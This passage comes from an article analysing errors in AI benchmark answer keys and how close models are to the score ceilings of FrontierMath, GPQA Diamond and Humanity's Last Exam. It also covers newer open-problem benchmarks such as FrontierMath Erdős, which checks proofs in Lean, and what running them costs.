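Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so at least 29 of the 41 are unchanged from version 1 and were not adjusted to suit a model's answer. 量子位 reports that OpenAI's tests had turned up more errors than expected, and that Epoch AI then screened the problems with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 before mathematicians reviewed them. The corrected problems are weaker evidence because Astra is a successor to GPT-5.5 and may share some of its mistakes.

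OpenAI also has the solutions to some Tier 4 problems, but in version 1 Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI later removed seven problems, all of them private, so if the arrangement is the same, between 13 and 20 withheld problems remain. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI didn't have. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the original 20 withheld problems but only 5 of the other 28, and GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had also done better on the withheld problems.

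On Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has all the questions but not all the solutions, the difference went the other way. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. That gap is small enough to be chance.

The pooled result, which counts a problem as solved if any model has ever solved it, is better evidence about the answer key than a single score. One model's misses may be lapses, but over many attempts the lapses should disappear while the wrong keys remain. Something like this happened on version 1, where more attempts had almost stopped helping by October 2025. Epoch AI reported that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other run had solved, even though 43% of the problems were still unsolved. On version 2 of Tier 4, the pooled score has reached 100%.

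Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that Astra's solution was quite close to his own, whereas in earlier solutions AI models had looked for numerical shortcuts. That makes the solution more impressive as mathematics, but slightly less useful as a check on the answer key than a numerical shortcut that gave the same answer, because two solvers who take the same route can make the same mistake.

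There is much less evidence about Tiers 1–3. Fable 5 scored 87%, which leaves about 37 of the 285 private problems unsolved, but the score alone can't show whether those problems are faulty or just hard.

### Why the same argument is weaker for GPQA

Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, missing about seven of the 198 questions. Recchia and colleagues had marked seven Diamond questions as unreliable. Some of the other 191 keys could still be wrong, because a solver can match a wrong key far more easily on a four-option test than on FrontierMath.

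The table shows how much a single match with a model's answer should change one's confidence that an answer key is correct. It assumes that a strong model matches 98% of correct keys. The starting error rate for FrontierMath is the share of problems changed in the 2026 audit, and the rate for GPQA is near the middle of the published estimates.

| Benchmark and situation | Chance that the key is faulty, before | Chance that a model matches a faulty key | Chance that the key is faulty, after a match |
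|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, answer unseen | 42% | 1% | 0.7% |
| GPQA, model guesses | 6% | 25% | 1.6% |
| GPQA, model often predicts or remembers the key | 6% | 60% | 3.8% |
| GPQA, model has memorised every key | 6% | 98% | 6% |

Even if 42% of FrontierMath's keys were suspect, one matching model answer per key would clear most of them. On GPQA, a match could remove anywhere from most of the doubt to none of it, depending on how the model got the answer. GPQA's questions and answers have been public since 2023, so the cases in the lower rows are a real possibility.

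Pooling attempts doesn't help identify wrong official answers either. A model that guesses at random ten times among four options has a 94% chance of picking the official answer at least once, even if that answer is wrong. With enough models and runs, each wrong official answer on GPQA will be picked at least once.

Anyone who has Astra's answers could check whether it missed the same seven questions that Recchia's experts distrusted. If it did, that would be good evidence that the answer key is wrong on those seven and that Astra hadn't memorised those answers. If Astra matched the key on most of them, memorisation or a shared misconception would look more likely, unless the experts were wrong about those questions.

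### Humanity's Last Exam is still below its ceiling

The ceiling for Humanity's Last Exam depends on which audit is right. The table assumes that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key and that Fable 5.1's score of 60.9% is on the original questions.

| Basis for the error rate | Error rate | Ceiling | Fable 5.1 on sound questions | Share of its misses due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
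| The organisers' check | 15.4% | 84.6% | 72% | 39% |
| Serious faults, estimated from HLE-Verified's scores | 19% | 81% | 75% | 49% |
| All changes to a question or key in HLE-Verified | 26% | 74% | 82% | 66% |
| FutureHouse's rate, if it held in every subject | 29% | 71% | 86% | 74% |

So the model has between 10 and 24 points left to gain. Under the two middle estimates, about half to two-thirds of its misses are on faulty questions. The true ceilings are probably somewhat higher, because the models Zhai and colleagues tested matched 8% to 20% of the answer keys that later changed.

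Fable 5.1's score also rules out the worst reading of HLE-Verified, in which all 689 undecided items are faulty, along with the roughly 650 whose question or key the auditors changed. In that case, the model could have scored at most about 46% by getting every sound item right, or 57% if it also matched a fifth of the faulty keys. Many of the undecided items must therefore be sound, unless the model has learned much of the public answer key.

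Anthropic's models score closer together when they have tools. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored 60.9%, 57.8% and 56.6% without tools, and 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% with them. A simple explanation is that all three can look up much the same facts. Scores also tend to bunch near a ceiling, but 65% is below even the lowest ceiling in the table.

### Problems whose answers nobody knows

When models can match nearly every answer key that experts write, one way to make a harder test is to use questions no expert has answered. The replies are then hard to mark because there is no key to compare them with.

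Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check, so nobody has to know a solution in advance. A problem might ask for a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. Epoch AI reported that by the end of July 2026 the benchmark had 50 problems, all of which mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve, and that AI had solved three of them.

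GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first confirmed solution. Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who contributed the problem, checked it, according to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. Three other models then solved the problem. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, used about 250,000 tokens, which would cost at most $6.25 at the price Vals AI lists. That figure covers only a successful attempt at a problem another model had already solved, so it isn't a fair estimate of what a new solution costs.

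Tests without an expert's answer key still have faulty items. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might reject correct solutions. Some of the programs check only for strong numerical evidence, so a wrong answer could pass. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) also cites Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. If so, a perfect solver would score 60% to 90%, and nobody knows which problems to leave out.

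Tests that run a program on a model's work have spread to other fields. Artificial Analysis's October list of evaluations includes Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks that specialists wrote and reviewed, each with its own tests. It also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, with improved instructions and checking programs, and a revised version of the physics benchmark CritPt, with 70 challenges instead of 71. The list doesn't give a cost or an error rate for any of them.

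### Sixty-eight conjectures and a proof checker

Most open problems require a proof, which an ordinary program can't check. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, therefore had models write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof.

Bloom runs a website that collects the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 unsolved ones, he chose 65 that he considered difficult and important. These became 68 conjectures in the benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It can use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but not the internet.

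A separate program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement. A model can't, for example, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial or add the conclusion as an assumption.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it eventually solved five:

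| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: how small a set's largest number can be if all its subsets have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: how many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
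| 548: when a graph must contain every tree of a given size | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates for the number of edges in graphs that avoid a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have the required property, and he conjectured that no other set could do better by more than a constant factor, but Astra showed that some can.

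### What the computing cost

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. That is close to the roughly $12,000 Epoch AI spent on each successful problem at the 2025 Berkeley weekend, where the writers already knew the answers.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software that enforced the budget used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 actually cost between $545 and $572, and the whole run cost about $37,000.

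The researchers corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. This excluded Astra's disproof of problem 1, which cost $405. Without the correction, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68, or 4.4%. The correction can't be exact, because a model may work differently when half its budget appears to be left than when the budget appears to have run out.

Including the extra attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on computing, or about $44,000 for each of the five solved problems. Much of that went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, none of which were solved.

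AI companies' announcements can make such results look much cheaper. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find ten new results would cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices. That is $200 a result, or perhaps $400 at Astra's prices. But the figure appears to cover only the successful attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

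A benchmark with an answer key is far cheaper to run. At Vals AI's listed prices and token counts, running Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions costs about $6. GPQA's makers paid $120,000 once, and everyone since has reused the key. Testing each new model on FrontierMath Erdős can cost another $20,400.

### Where the errors go

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't tell whether the conjecture means what the mathematician intended. One conjecture in the benchmark is that the sum of 1/(2! − 1), 1/(3! − 1), 1/(4! − 1) and so on is irrational. Suppose someone carelessly entered the terms as whole numbers. Lean rounds whole-number division down, so 1/5 would become 0, as would every later term, and the sum would be exactly 1. A model could then "disprove" the conjecture in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof. (The example is invented, but the rounding is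 real.)

Fifty of the 68 statements came from Google DeepMind's open collection of formal conjectures. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. In its announcement, Epoch AI said it was looking for more expert reviewers because its own staff aren't Lean specialists and errors may remain.

If a mistake makes a conjecture too easy, mathematicians should notice once a model solves it, because they will want to read the result. So far they have only five such results to check. A mistake that makes a conjecture harder or impossible is more likely to stay hidden, because no model will solve the conjecture and it will just look hard, as FrontierMath problems with wrong answer keys did.

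Lean doesn't remove ambiguity either. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a model settled nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems but unambiguously solved only four of the seven. One of the others used the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. The model disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the claim is still open for a third.

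Lean also makes the task harder than finding a proof, so a model on a $300 budget may find the right argument and still score zero. When an OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, the written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

The alternative is to let models write proofs in ordinary language and pay people to read them. The First Proof project did this in its second round, with ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees on each submission. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could also ask for revisions and judge a proof's originality, which Lean can't do, but their judgements were partly subjective.

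First Proof needed 78 to 117 reviews. If each took five hours at the $62.50 an hour that Epoch AI's job advertisement implied, they would have cost $24,000 to $37,000. By the same calculation, reviewing one model's proofs of all 68 Erdős conjectures would cost about $53,000, more than twice the computing budget, and each new model's proofs would need new reviews. Even when Lean has accepted a proof, experts need to work out what is new in it. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects it to take some time to understand.

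### Two problems out of 68

With so few solutions, scores on these tests are imprecise. A result of 2 out of 68 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%, if the conjectures are treated as a sample of similar ones. A score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even if two models are equally good, when they solve two different problems between them, the same model will have solved both about half the time.

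Astra solved both problems every time it tried, so its two successes weren't luck. The other four models failed on both, though they had only one attempt each. It is less certain that Astra would have done as well on a different list of 68 conjectures.

A single discovery can also count more than once. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, provided the standard axioms settle it, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. Proving any one of them would disprove the other two, so a model that did so could gain three points out of 68, more than Astra's total score.
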